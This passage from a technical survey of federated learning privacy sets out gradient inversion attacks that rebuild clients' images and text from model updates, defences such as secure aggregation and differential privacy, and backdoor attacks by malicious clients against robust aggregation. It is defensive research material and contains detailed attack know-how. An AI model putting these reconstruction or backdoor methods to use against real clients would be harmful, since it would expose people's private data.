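A server can get around this by simulating the client's training. It invents examples, takes the same steps from the same starting weights, and adjusts the examples until its final weights match the client's. In the example above, the true pair leads to exactly 0.62. But the simulation has to copy the client's training closely, since the same two examples in the opposite order lead to 0.56. According to Wang and colleagues, the server needs to know the number of examples, the batch size, the learning rate, any momentum or weight decay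 (common adjustments to each step), and usually the labels. It also has to work out how each pixel affects the final weights through every simulated step, which takes more computation as the number of steps grows.

Du and colleagues proved that, for a fully connected network, the reconstruction error grows with the number of training steps the client takes. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with four images, gradient matching had an LPIPS (lower means a closer reconstruction) of 0.02 after one step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. Simulating the client's training hardly helped when the client trained in small batches. After ten batches, a server that knew the client's settings and simulated its training scored 0.143, and one that treated the update as a single gradient scored 0.145.

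FedLeak also gets worse with every additional step, but it starts out much better. The table gives the PSNR, in decibels, for batches of 16 images from Lung-Colon Cancer, a public collection of microscope pictures of tissue. The best earlier attack uses a generative model and needs data similar to the client's.

| Local steps | FedLeak | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 11.0 |
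| 4 | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| 12 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

The clients' learning rate may explain part of this result. If the clients in the example above used a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the server would calculate −7.98, almost the same as −8, because the weight barely moves between steps. Many small steps then amount to a single gradient over all the client's examples. Fan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001. The clients' weights would have moved much further in each step in Wang and colleagues' tests of ordinary training, which used 0.01.

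Twelve steps is also few for a full pass over a client's data, and results from giving each simulated client 200 images. In their ordinary training tests on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues gave each client 500 images and five passes in batches of 32, or about 78 steps. A hospital with 5,000 images would take about 156 steps in one pass with the same batch size. None of the four studies tested an attack on an update that long. SPEAR++ showed that exact recovery can sometimes work with many local steps, but only on a wide fully connected network.

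### Batch size, resolution and content

All four studies found that larger batches are harder to reconstruct, but none found that they are safe. Huang and colleagues gave the attacker the labels and batch statistics and measured an average LPIPS of 0.19 for single images and 0.45 for batches of 16 and of 32. The best image from the batches of 32 scored 0.18, about as good as the average single image, so the average understates the risk for images that are easy to reconstruct. Huang and colleagues concluded that batches smaller than 32 are not safe even with some weak defences.

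Du and colleagues tested batches of up to 100 images and resolutions of up to 512×512 pixels. The attacks worked well below about 30 images and 64×64 pixels and poorly above that. They also proved that if a batch contains more pixel values than the network has weights, at least one other batch can produce the same gradient. This limit rarely stops attacks in practice. A batch would need about 78 colour photographs at 224×224 pixels, or about 3,800 at 32×32, to match the roughly 11.7 million weights of a ResNet-18.

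FedLeak went beyond these practical limits. On 224×224 photographs of skin lesions, the PSNR of its reconstructions fell only from 23.4 decibels for batches of 16 to 22.2 for batches of 64. On the tissue pictures, it fell from 18.4 to 16.1. Image content therefore seems to matter at least as much as batch size. When Fan and colleagues sorted the tissue pictures by how much neighbouring pixels differ, the smoothest fifth reached 19.6 decibels and the most detailed fifth 16.1.

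The private information in an image is often in its fine detail. Du and colleagues reconstructed clocks with the right outline but the wrong time, and pictures with writing in which only the background survived. An attacker may therefore be able to tell what kind of object a photograph shows but be unable to read a document in it.

### Stage of training and choice of network

Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks over 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 and found that the attacks worked only in the early rounds. With VGG-11, the PSNR fell below ten decibels after about 15 rounds and stayed there. They explain that in a trained network, small changes to the image change the gradient more sharply, so the attack's search for the image is more likely to get stuck.

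FedLeak's reconstructions lost less quality than those of older attacks when the model was pretrained. With batches of 32 tissue images, it reached 19.6 decibels on random weights and 17.7 on pretrained ones, and Fan and colleagues saw little further change after the first few rounds. Clients who join late in training may therefore be less protected than results from older attacks suggest.

Some early results also depended on unusual starting weights. Wang and colleagues found that the code for several attacks drew these weights from the range −0.5 to 0.5. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, defaults to a range that shrinks as layers get wider. For a layer with 400 inputs, the default range is −0.05 to 0.05, ten times narrower. Reconstructions were much noisier on networks that started from the default weights.

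Other details of a network's architecture also affect how much it reveals. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back in. Du and colleagues found that removing any one of these connections made reconstruction much worse, especially if it was near the input. In a small convolutional network, removing the ReLUs or the pooling layers made the attack more accurate, while using smaller filters or removing the biases made it less accurate.

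The effect of network size is less clear. Guo and colleagues found a large ResNet harder to attack than a small one, but Fan and colleagues found the opposite. FedLeak's PSNR on tissue images rose from 17.7 decibels with ResNet-10 to 18.9 with ResNet-34, and to 19.4 with a version of ResNet-10 that had five times as many channels. Fan and colleagues suggest that a larger network provides more equations but makes them harder to solve, so an attack benefits only if its search is good enough. Both kinds of attack worked less well on vision transformers. FedLeak reached 15.6 decibels on one, and Geiping and colleagues' attack failed even on single images in Wang and colleagues' tests.

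### Whether the studies contradict each other

Fan and colleagues, who proposed FedLeak, agree with the sceptics that the older attacks work poorly. In their tests, Geiping and colleagues' method and GradInversion scored between 8 and 12 decibels, which is close to random noise. Both sides also agree that local training steps help protect the client. They disagree mainly about trained networks and updates of about ten steps, where the sceptics' attacks failed but FedLeak still recovered some information about the data.

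How serious that is depends on how to read the 20% figure. Fan and colleagues asked three volunteers whether each reconstruction and its original showed strongly overlapping content. After 12 local steps, the volunteers said yes for 20.4% of the images, against 0.35% for the best earlier attack. Leaking a fifth of a hospital's images would be a serious breach, but these images were tissue samples from only five classes, and seeing the same kind of tissue in two pictures may not reveal anything about the patient.

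The sceptical conclusions also rest on attacks that others have since improved. Du and colleagues wrote that an honest-but-curious server could use algebra to recover only a single image from a shallow network. SPEAR had already recovered larger batches, and in 2026 the cascade attack recovered much larger ones, although it needs a single gradient and a fully connected first layer.

### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

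Organisations that adapt a large pretrained model together often use low-rank adaptation, because it greatly reduces what clients upload. For example, a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ weight matrix $W$ has a million values. The client keeps $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $P$ ($1{,}000 \times r$) and $Q$ ($r \times 1{,}000$), and the model uses $W + PQ$. With a rank $r$ of 16, the client uploads 32,000 values instead of a million.

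If $G$ is the gradient that the full matrix would have had, the client's gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = G\,Q^{\top} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q} = P^{\top} G.$$

The server therefore receives 16 mixtures of the columns of $G$ and 16 mixtures of its rows. Training usually starts with $P$ at zero, so the gradient for $Q$ is also zero in the first step.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise*, published in November 2026, shows that this does not always protect the images. Earlier attacks on a vision transformer adapted in this way often returned pictures with their patches in the wrong places, because the model's position embeddings stay frozen during fine-tuning and produce no gradient. In the new attack, the server adds trainable position embeddings to the later layers before training begins. Their gradients help the server put the patches in order, while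 a generative model keeps the images realistic.

On single CIFAR-10 images, this raised the PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels. The gain was nearly eight decibels on 128×128 face images and almost 12 on 64×64 car images. It was nearly nine for batches of four, but smaller for batches of 16 and 32. Reducing the rank to 16 did not remove the gain. Taking several local steps protected clients much better. When a client held 16 images and took two to eight steps, the PSNR was only about 13 to 14 decibels with the added embeddings and 11 without them.

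*Breaking the Privacy Promise* describes the server as honest-but-curious because it follows the protocol once training starts and does not tamper with the weights. But a server that adds embeddings in order to read its clients' data behaves much like a malicious one. Clients have difficulty recognising the attack because the embeddings also improve the model's accuracy, which gives the server an innocent reason to include them. Two other attacks on fine-tuning, PEFTLeak and MineGRAD, rely on altered weights, which clients have a better chance of noticing.

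### Language models and reinforcement learning

Du and colleagues doubted that gradient inversion threatens large language models. They pointed out that most attacks on text targeted classifiers, that GPT-3 trained on batches of up to 3.2 million tokens, and that federated clients often share only small adapter matrices. The newer TIGER attack weakens the first objection because it also works on a model that generates text. GPT-3's batch size is also a poor guide to federated learning, where each client's update covers only its own text.

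The point about adapters is stronger. DAGER relies on the rows of $G$ being mixtures of the client's token embeddings. With low-rank adaptation, the server receives only $r$ such mixtures, which can span the space of those embeddings only if the client's text has no more than $r$ tokens. With a rank of 16, that would be about one sentence.

Du and colleagues also note that text needs better measures of privacy loss. If an attack returns "The cat is on the hat" instead of "The cat is on the mat", nearly every word is correct but the meaning has changed. Scores that count matching words can therefore overstate a leak, though this matters less for attacks that recover almost every word.

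In federated reinforcement learning, clients train a shared model to choose actions. Each training example contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. A common loss compares the model's estimate of an action's value with a target, which is the reward plus a discounted value for the next state. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 10 gives a target of 10, and so does a reward of 5.5 followed by a state worth 5. The reward and next state affect the gradient only through this target, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two cases from the gradient alone. The attack in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) narrows the possibilities by penalising unlikely states, rewards outside the possible range, and next states that a model of the environment does not predict. The paper reports successful reconstructions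 on control and driving tasks, with an attacker who already has 0.3% of the training data.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The evidence on both sides comes from simulations in which researchers chose the clients, the data and the training settings. None of these studies attacked a deployed system. Huang and colleagues and Du and colleagues used public image collections, as did Fan and colleagues, even for their medical images. Wang and colleagues write about "production federated learning" but ran their tests in an open-source research framework.

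A lack of public cases would not be strong evidence of safety either. A passive server needs only the updates it already receives, and its attack leaves no trace on the client's device. In most systems, only the operator could carry out such an attack, and only the operator would know about it. Computing time would not prevent an operator from targeting a few clients, since FedLeak's full search takes about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

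## What protects clients, and at what cost?

Most protections change what the server receives from a client. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of many updates, differential privacy adds noise, and some simpler methods delete or distort part of each update. These simpler methods usually reduce accuracy less, but attackers have found ways around many of them.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

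Secure aggregation relies on random numbers that cancel when the server adds up the updates. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send updates of 5, 2 and 4 for one weight. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. All results wrap around at 100, so 105 becomes 5 and −13 becomes 87. Say the masks are 40 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 25 for B and C.

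| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40, +7 | 52 |
| B | 2 | −40, +25 | 87 |
| C | 4 | −7, −25 | 72 |

The three numbers add up to 211, which wraps around to 11, the correct total. The server learns nothing else about A's update, because a random mask makes every number equally likely.

Google researchers led by Keith Bonawitz published the best-known protocol of this kind in 2016. Each pair of clients derives a shared secret from keys exchanged through the server, but the server cannot work out the secret. The pair then expands it into a separate mask for each weight in the model.

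Phones often go offline partway through a round. If B disappears before sending anything, the server gets 52 + 72 = 124, or 24, instead of 9, because the masks that A and C shared with B no longer cancel. Clients therefore give each other pieces of their secrets in advance, and if enough of them stay online, they can help the server remove the leftover masks. If B's number then arrived late, the server could strip off the shared masks and read it, so each client also adds a private mask, which the others help to remove only if that client's update arrived in time.

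The exact total can still reveal a lot. If the server controls A and C, it can subtract their updates and get B's. It may also be able to estimate B's update by comparing rounds. If B skips the next round and the other two send nearly the same updates as before, the two totals differ by about B's update. A malicious server can also isolate a client by sending inconsistent models, as an earlier section described.

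With many honest clients, the server must invert a gradient over a very large batch, which is harder. If 100 clients each use 16 images, the sum covers 1,600 images, far more than passive attacks have recovered from networks of ordinary size. But the sum still reveals typed words, and a malicious server can still sort examples into bins.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes secure aggregation as a practical middle ground. General-purpose cryptographic methods need much more computing and communication. One such method is homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up encrypted updates.

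### Clipping and noise

Secure aggregation does not limit what the total or the finished model reveals. Differentially private training does, by bounding each contribution and then adding enough noise to mask it. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe the standard algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In each step, the training program:

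1. includes each example in the batch with probability $q$;
2. computes each example's gradient and clips it, which means shortening it to length $C$ if it is longer;
3. adds up the clipped gradients;
4. adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every value in the sum.

In symbols, the result is

$$g = \sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, C^2\sigma^2 I), \qquad \mathrm{clip}_C(v) = \frac{v}{\max\{1, \|v\|/C\}}.$$

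Suppose $C$ is 1 and the batch has two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Without clipping, the first example would contribute ten times as much to the sum as the second. Clipping ensures that adding or removing any one example changes the sum by a distance of at most 1, which determines how much noise the program must add.

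Clients can clip their whole update instead of each example's gradient. The differential privacy guarantee then covers everything one client contributes in a round.

Every step reveals a little more, so the program keeps track of a privacy budget. After $T$ steps, the budget is roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

With 1% of the examples in each step, 10,000 steps, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.4. Doubling the noise halves $\varepsilon$, and quadrupling the steps doubles it. In practice, developers use numerical methods that give tighter values. According to Hayes and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ must be about 1 to prevent an attacker from working out whether a particular example was in the training data.

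### Who adds the noise

Noise added by the server protects clients from each other and from anyone who later studies the model, but not from the server, which sees their exact updates first. A client that distrusts the server has to add noise before sending its update. The table compares the options for 100 clients with a clipping length of 1, when the protected output needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.

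| Who adds the noise | Noise per client | Noise in the sum | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | None | 1 | Exact clipped updates |
| Each client, to protect its own update | 1 | 10 | Noisy updates |
| All clients together, with secure aggregation | 0.1 | 1 | A noisy sum |

Independent noise from 100 clients partly cancels, but the sum still has 10 times as much noise as one client's update, and 10 times as much as the server would have added. The third option avoids the extra noise, but it depends on secure aggregation and on clients adding their share. If half of them do not, the noise in the sum falls to about 0.7 times the intended amount.

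Client-side noise is especially harmful to training when the model is large. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, but clients add noise to every weight. With 10 million weights, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per weight has a total length of about 3,200, while the clipped update has a length of at most 1. Training can only work if the server averages over many clients and many rounds.

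Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, measured how much accuracy is lost at $\varepsilon = 4$ when clients add noise before the server combines their updates. With 20 clients, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 29.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 59.9% on clothing pictures. Using 100 clients hardly helped on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 76.2% to 32.0%. Two newer differentially private methods reached 50.9% and 52.2% on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, but still lost nearly 20 points. The networks were small and trained for 200 rounds, so these figures do not show what a very large population of phones could achieve.

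### How much noise prevents reconstruction

Reconstructing an example requires much more information than detecting that it was in the training data, so preventing reconstruction should take less noise. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) formalises this for an attacker who knows the training algorithm and every training example except one. Few real attackers know this much, but a limit that holds for such an attacker also holds for weaker ones.

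The limit depends on $\kappa$, the attacker's best chance of guessing the missing example, to within a chosen error, without seeing the model or its gradients. For $T$ steps of DP-SGD on the full dataset, the chance of a successful reconstruction is at most

$$\exp\left(-\max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\kappa}} - \sqrt{\frac{T}{2\sigma^2}}\right\}^2\right).$$

Another common measure of the privacy budget is $\rho = T/(2\sigma^2)$. The table gives the limit for 100 steps and an attacker whose blind guess succeeds one time in a million, with $\varepsilon$ calculated for $\delta = 0.00001$.

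| Noise $\sigma$ | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible chance of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | About 1 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 2 | About 12 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 12.5 | About 36 | 97% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 12 is far too weak to hide whether someone's data was in the training set, but here it keeps the chance of reconstruction below 1%. This limit depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker has narrowed the example down to ten equally likely candidates, the limit for $\sigma = 5$ rises from 0.5% to 99%, which makes it practically useless.

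Balle and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions on the attacker's prior knowledge, $\varepsilon$ can grow with the number of values in a record and still prevent reconstruction, as long as it grows more slowly than that number. Longer records allow a larger $\varepsilon$ because they are much harder to guess blindly.

Hayes and colleagues tested how much noise stops gradient inversion. Their attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, subtracts the contributions of the known examples, and searches for one image that fits all the steps. The attack began to work well at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. An earlier theorem by other researchers is much more pessimistic. It guarantees only that the mean squared error is at least $1/(4(e^{\varepsilon}-1))$, about 0.00001 at $\varepsilon = 10$, which would allow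 a nearly perfect reconstruction.

The attacker in this experiment knew only the image's size and the range of its pixel values, so the result does not show that an $\varepsilon$ of 100 is safe. Hayes and colleagues therefore also gave the attacker a shortlist of candidates. For this case they derived a tighter upper limit and designed an attack that nearly reached it. They also found that training runs with the same $\varepsilon$ but different settings could differ considerably in how easy they were to attack, so $\varepsilon$ alone does not reliably measure protection against reconstruction.

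Researchers have tried in several newer papers to determine more exactly how much noise is enough. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that in differentially private linear regression, reconstruction becomes feasible when $\rho$ is about equal to the number of values in the record. A 32×32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, which would put the threshold far above the budgets in the table. But if the attacker knows that the data lies in a lower-dimensional space, the threshold falls to the dimension of that space. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so the threshold for real images could be much lower. The result covers only linear regression, not deep networks.

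*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) reduces the noise by promising less. Ordinary differential privacy has to hide the change from any example to any other, while this version hides only changes between examples within a distance $r$ of each other. An attacker may therefore learn roughly what an example looks like but not its details. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ on the output, the chance of reconstruction is at most

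$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\Delta}{s}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change in the output that such a swap can cause, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If $\Delta/s$ is 2 and a blind guess succeeds one time in a million, the limit is about 0.3%. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) covers three kinds of privacy risk with bounds based on f-DP, which describes how well an attacker can tell two datasets apart with a whole curve instead of the two numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

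A developer can also calculate the minimum reconstruction error for a particular system. The algorithm in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) computes it from the noise settings of every training run on the data and separate samples used to estimate how predictable the data is. A developer can also start from a target budget and solve for the noise. If there are no samples to spare, a stated upper limit on the data's variance can replace part of the estimate, but the resulting bound is looser.

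### Deleting or disguising parts of the update

Many defences are heuristic, meaning they make known attacks fail but do not guarantee protection against all attacks. Gradient pruning keeps only the values largest in magnitude, and sign compression keeps only whether each value is positive or negative. Pruning half the values of the gradient (0.9, −0.02, 0.3, −0.5) leaves (0.9, 0, 0, −0.5), while sign compression leaves (1, −1, 1, −1). Both methods also reduce the amount of data clients upload.

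Other defences target particular parts of the attack. Soteria perturbs the features that enter a fully connected layer, which in practice removes some of that layer's gradient values. Automatic transformation search (ATS) trains on heavily altered versions of the images, and PRECODE inserts a bottleneck into the network to hide the data.

Balunović and colleagues had defeated Soteria, ATS and PRECODE by 2022, according to *Concealing Sensitive Samples against Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Wu, Hayat and colleagues, 2022). An attacker can ignore the gradient values that Soteria removes and match the rest, even without knowing which layer they were removed from. Images protected by ATS are easy to reconstruct in the first rounds of training. PRECODE fails if even one bias gradient is non-zero, because the attacker can then recover the input by division.

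Wu, Hayat and colleagues propose protecting only the most sensitive examples, such as skin photographs that show a tattoo. The client adds artificial images that look different from the sensitive ones but have similar gradients, then adjusts the combined gradient so that it still points in a useful direction for training. This should make it hard for an attacker to tell which image produced which part of the gradient.

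Ren and Zhang compared several defences on CIFAR-10, with three clients that each took one step on a batch of 16. They used a ResNet-18 with sigmoids instead of ReLUs, which made the model easier to attack. The table gives the model's accuracy and, for two attacks, the similarity (SSIM) between the original and reconstructed images. CI-Net, published in 2023, searches for the weights of a generator network whose images match the gradient.

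| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, Geiping and colleagues' attack | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of values | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Outpost (Wang and colleagues) | 61.7% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.004$ | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Pruning appears to stop the older attack almost completely but does little against the newer one, CI-Net. On chest X-rays, the pruning defence Soteria reduced the older attack's score from 0.33 to 0.04 but left CI-Net's at 0.96, about the same as without any defence.

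The noise in the last row is far too weak to give a meaningful differential privacy guarantee. If $\sigma$ is the noise relative to the clipping length, as in Ren and Zhang's formulas, a single step on the full dataset would give a $\rho$ of more than 31,000. The noise made these attacks harder, but better ones may still succeed.

Studies also differ on how much computing time Soteria adds. Ren and Zhang measured 9,349 seconds per pass over the data with Soteria and 84 seconds without a defence. CENSOR, which proposes a newer defence, reports that Soteria added only 0.3%.

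### Training an attack on defended updates

Ordinary gradient matching does badly against these defences partly because its objective assumes an intact gradient. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, avoid this problem by training a network to undo the defence. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server with some images similar to the client's. It proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of its own images on the current shared model.
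2. Apply the client's defence to these gradients.
3. Train a network to predict each image from its defended gradient.
4. Feed the client's defended gradient into the trained network.

The server does not need a new objective for each defence, because the network learns from examples what information the defence leaves in the gradients. Training it took about an hour and a half on one graphics card. The table gives the mean squared error for single CIFAR-10 images and LeNet, a small network with 15,000 weights.

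| Defence | Geiping and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues | Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sign compression | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| Pruning 99% of values | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

On defended gradients, most of the older attacks had a larger error than a uniform grey picture would (roughly 0.06). The trained network did clearly better, even though pruning left it only about 150 numbers per image. Its errors of 0.012 to 0.029 still correspond to fairly rough pictures, with a PSNR of about 15 to 19 decibels.

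The attack needs little data. With 5,000 images it worked nearly as well as with 50,000, and with 500 it still beat the older attacks on defended gradients. When the server had only pictures of other kinds of objects, the errors were at first very high. Wu, Chen and colleagues reduced them by adding artificial images with the same wave patterns as ordinary photographs, which brought the error on gradients defended with noise to 0.029.

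The results on text were similar. On sentences from a grammar test, using the language model BERT, the attack recovered 64% of tokens after sign compression, 59% after pruning and 54% after noise. An older attack recovered between 2% and 6%. On another dataset, a server that knew only how often each word occurs recovered at least 86% of tokens under every defence.

The tests were small, with batches of at most four images or one text. The largest image network had 270,000 weights, so the attack might not scale to the models and batches used in real training. The results show that noise chosen because it stopped one attack may not stop another. They do not contradict the theorems on differential privacy, which hold for every possible attacker, including one that trains a network.

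### Defences proposed since 2025

In *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the client tries to send an update that is useful for training but perpendicular to the true gradient. It draws a random direction for each layer, removes the part that points along the gradient and rescales the rest to the gradient's length. It makes 20 such candidates, tries each on its own data and sends the one that lowers the loss most.

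CENSOR lowered the PSNR of ImageNet pictures reconstructed by GIFD, an attack that uses a GAN, from 21.4 to 13.3 decibels. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was about 86% after 2,000 rounds with or without the defence. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues designed CENSOR for the first few rounds, since the attacks they tested hardly worked later. The FedLeak attack still works later in training, which weakens that reasoning.

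The method also has a more basic problem, because a small step perpendicular to the gradient barely changes the loss. Ren and Zhang prove that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, such a step can never lower it. They also report that an error in CENSOR's defence function makes the update partly follow the true gradient, and that training might fail once the error is corrected. In the published pseudocode, the client starts with its original gradient as the best candidate and replaces it only if a perpendicular one lowers the loss. If none of the 20 perpendicular candidates does, the client sends the original gradient unprotected.

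Ren and Zhang's own proposal from November 2026, NODE (near orthogonal gradient projection), keeps the true gradient and adds much larger noise perpendicular to it. The client chooses the cosine between the true gradient and the update. A cosine of 0.1 means the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. Since the noise shrinks along with the gradient, it does not swamp the training signal in later rounds as ordinary noise does. At a cosine of 0.1, NODE reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an SSIM of 0.03 against Geiping and colleagues' attack and 0.08 against CI-Net, better than any defence in the table above.

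However, if the noise is perpendicular to the gradient, a server could use this to check its guesses about the client's data. Suppose the true gradient is (2, 0, 0) and the client adds the noise (0, 6, 8), so that it sends (2, 6, 8). If the server guesses the right data, it can compute the gradient (2, 0, 0) and take its dot product with the update. This gives 4, the squared length of the gradient, because the noise contributes nothing. A wrong guess with the gradient (1, 1, 0) gives 8, although its squared length is 2. The server could therefore identify the client's data in a shortlist that included it.

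This also casts doubt on Ren and Zhang's theorem that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD with comparable noise. Differential privacy requires that the same output could plausibly come from neighbouring datasets, but here an attacker can tell the datasets apart with a simple calculation. Ren and Zhang's experiments did not include an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

The other proposal from November 2026, HyperFL++ by Guo, Huang and colleagues, changes what clients share. Each client keeps the last part of its classifier and a list of 128 numbers private. A second network, the hypernetwork, turns these numbers into the weights of the rest of the classifier. Clients send the server only the hypernetwork's weights. Guo, Huang and colleagues argue that the server cannot run the usual search because it lacks what clients keep private. They report higher accuracy than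 FedAvg in most of their tests, perhaps because each client gets a model adapted to its own data.

In the HyperFL++ privacy test, Geiping and colleagues' attack reached a PSNR of 8.3 decibels on single CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.2 for FedAvg, but the attack was not designed for HyperFL++. The gradient of a hypernetwork's last layer is normally the gradient of the weights it generates, multiplied by the layer's inputs. Without compression, a server might therefore recover the direction of the ordinary gradient after a single step and then have to guess only the missing classifier. HyperFL++ compresses the hypernetwork and has clients train for several passes, which would both make this harder. No one has yet reported trying this attack.

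Of these three defences, only CENSOR was tested against an attacker who adapted to it. This attacker generated perpendicular gradients as the client does and averaged them to cancel the randomness. The reconstructions barely improved, with PSNR rising from 13.3 to 13.4 decibels. Averaging is a fairly weak test, because the client sends only one update and the attacker's own random gradients contain no information about the client's data. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues leave attacks with a specially trained generator to future work. An attack like Learning to Invert would be a more demanding test of all three defences.

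### What deployed systems use

Large deployments rely mainly on differential privacy and secure aggregation rather than heuristic defences. Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case. In 2023, Google reported that all of Gboard's neural networks for predicting the next word had differential privacy guarantees and that future ones would need them too. It had trained more than 20 of these networks, with privacy budgets $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2. By the formula above, if an attacker would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly, a $\rho$ of 2 limits their success rate to at most 0.5%.

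The server adds the noise in this system, so the guarantee protects against people who study the finished models but does not by itself stop Google's server from inverting an update. Two of the models also used secure aggregation. Google reported that pretraining on public data helped keep the models useful. Training across a very large population of phones also reduces the accuracy lost to the noise.

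In 2025, Google described a different approach for finding new words that people type. Phones encrypt their data so that only approved software can process it, inside protected hardware that is meant to keep even the operator out. The software adds noise before it releases any results. Clients have to trust the hardware and the published software instead of the operator's promises. The same year, Apple described a system in which devices compare artificial messages with a user's real emails and add noise to their answers before sending them. Both systems collect statistics rather than train a model on gradients.

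Collaborations between hospitals are less well protected, since few medical projects use differential privacy, according to a review that Fan and colleagues cite. Noise reduces the model's accuracy most in small groups, because averaging over few clients cancels less of it. Secure aggregation also hides each client's update less well when the sum includes only a few.

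## How can a server judge a model without seeing client data?

A server that combines updates from many clients has to expect some harmful ones. Robust aggregation rules limit the damage, but each rule assumes something about what harmful updates look like, and attackers can design updates that break the assumption. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, trained a digit classifier with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The trimmed mean, one of the rules they tested, drops the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. With this rule, the model misclassified 6% of test images when the attackers sent random noise and 27% when they sent updates designed to exploit the rule. The median did slightly better against the designed updates (23%) but worse against noise (16%).

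Combining several defences doesn't solve the problem either. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared defences on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Each cell below gives the model's average accuracy on ordinary images, then the share of images with the backdoor trigger to which it gave the attacker's label.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Clipping and median | FLTrust | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Learned defence |
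|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% / 10% | 53% / 12% | 71% / 11% | 71% / 11% | 71% / 10% |
| Reversed updates | 14% / 3% | 52% / 12% | 68% / 11% | 67% / 10% | 69% / 6% |
| Backdoor | 71% / 100% | 52% / 53% | 71% / 100% | 71% / 11% | 71% / 1% |
| Backdoor split among clients | 70% / 78% | 49% / 63% | 70% / 80% | 66% / 99% | 67% / 28% |

FLTrust compares client updates with one that the server computes itself, and NeuroClip caps the outputs of neurons in the finished model. Together they stopped the ordinary backdoor but not the split one, in which each malicious client plants part of the trigger. Their figures for the ordinary backdoor match those for no attack to four digits, which may be a copying error. Clipping and the median reduced accuracy by 18 points even without an attack.

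The learned defence changes its settings in every round. It was trained on these same attacks in simulation, so the comparison favours it, but the results suggest that adjustable settings can handle a wider range of attacks. To learn which settings work, the server needs a score for each round.

### The game between server and attackers

Li and colleagues describe training as a game in which each round is one move. The state is $w^t$, the shared model at the start of the round. Because a model can have millions of weights, the learning program receives only the model's last two hidden layers.

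The server's action sets the maximum length of an update, the share of values to trim at each end, and the strength of a post-training defence such as NeuroClip. The attackers' action is the set of updates they send. The server combines all the updates under its settings to produce the next state.

The reward is the negative of the model's average loss on client data:

$$r^t = -F(\hat{w}^t), \qquad F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w, D_i)$$

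Here $f(w, D_i)$ is the average loss of model $w$ on client $i$'s data, $n$ is the number of clients, and $\hat{w}^t$ is the model after the post-training defence. The server applies that defence to a copy of the model for scoring and continues training with the original. Clients receive the defended version only when training ends or when they leave.

The server tries to maximise the total reward over many rounds, with later rewards counting slightly less. It does not know the attackers' goal or method, so it first practises against many simulated attacks and then adapts to the real one. In symbols, it looks for a starting policy $\theta$ that solves

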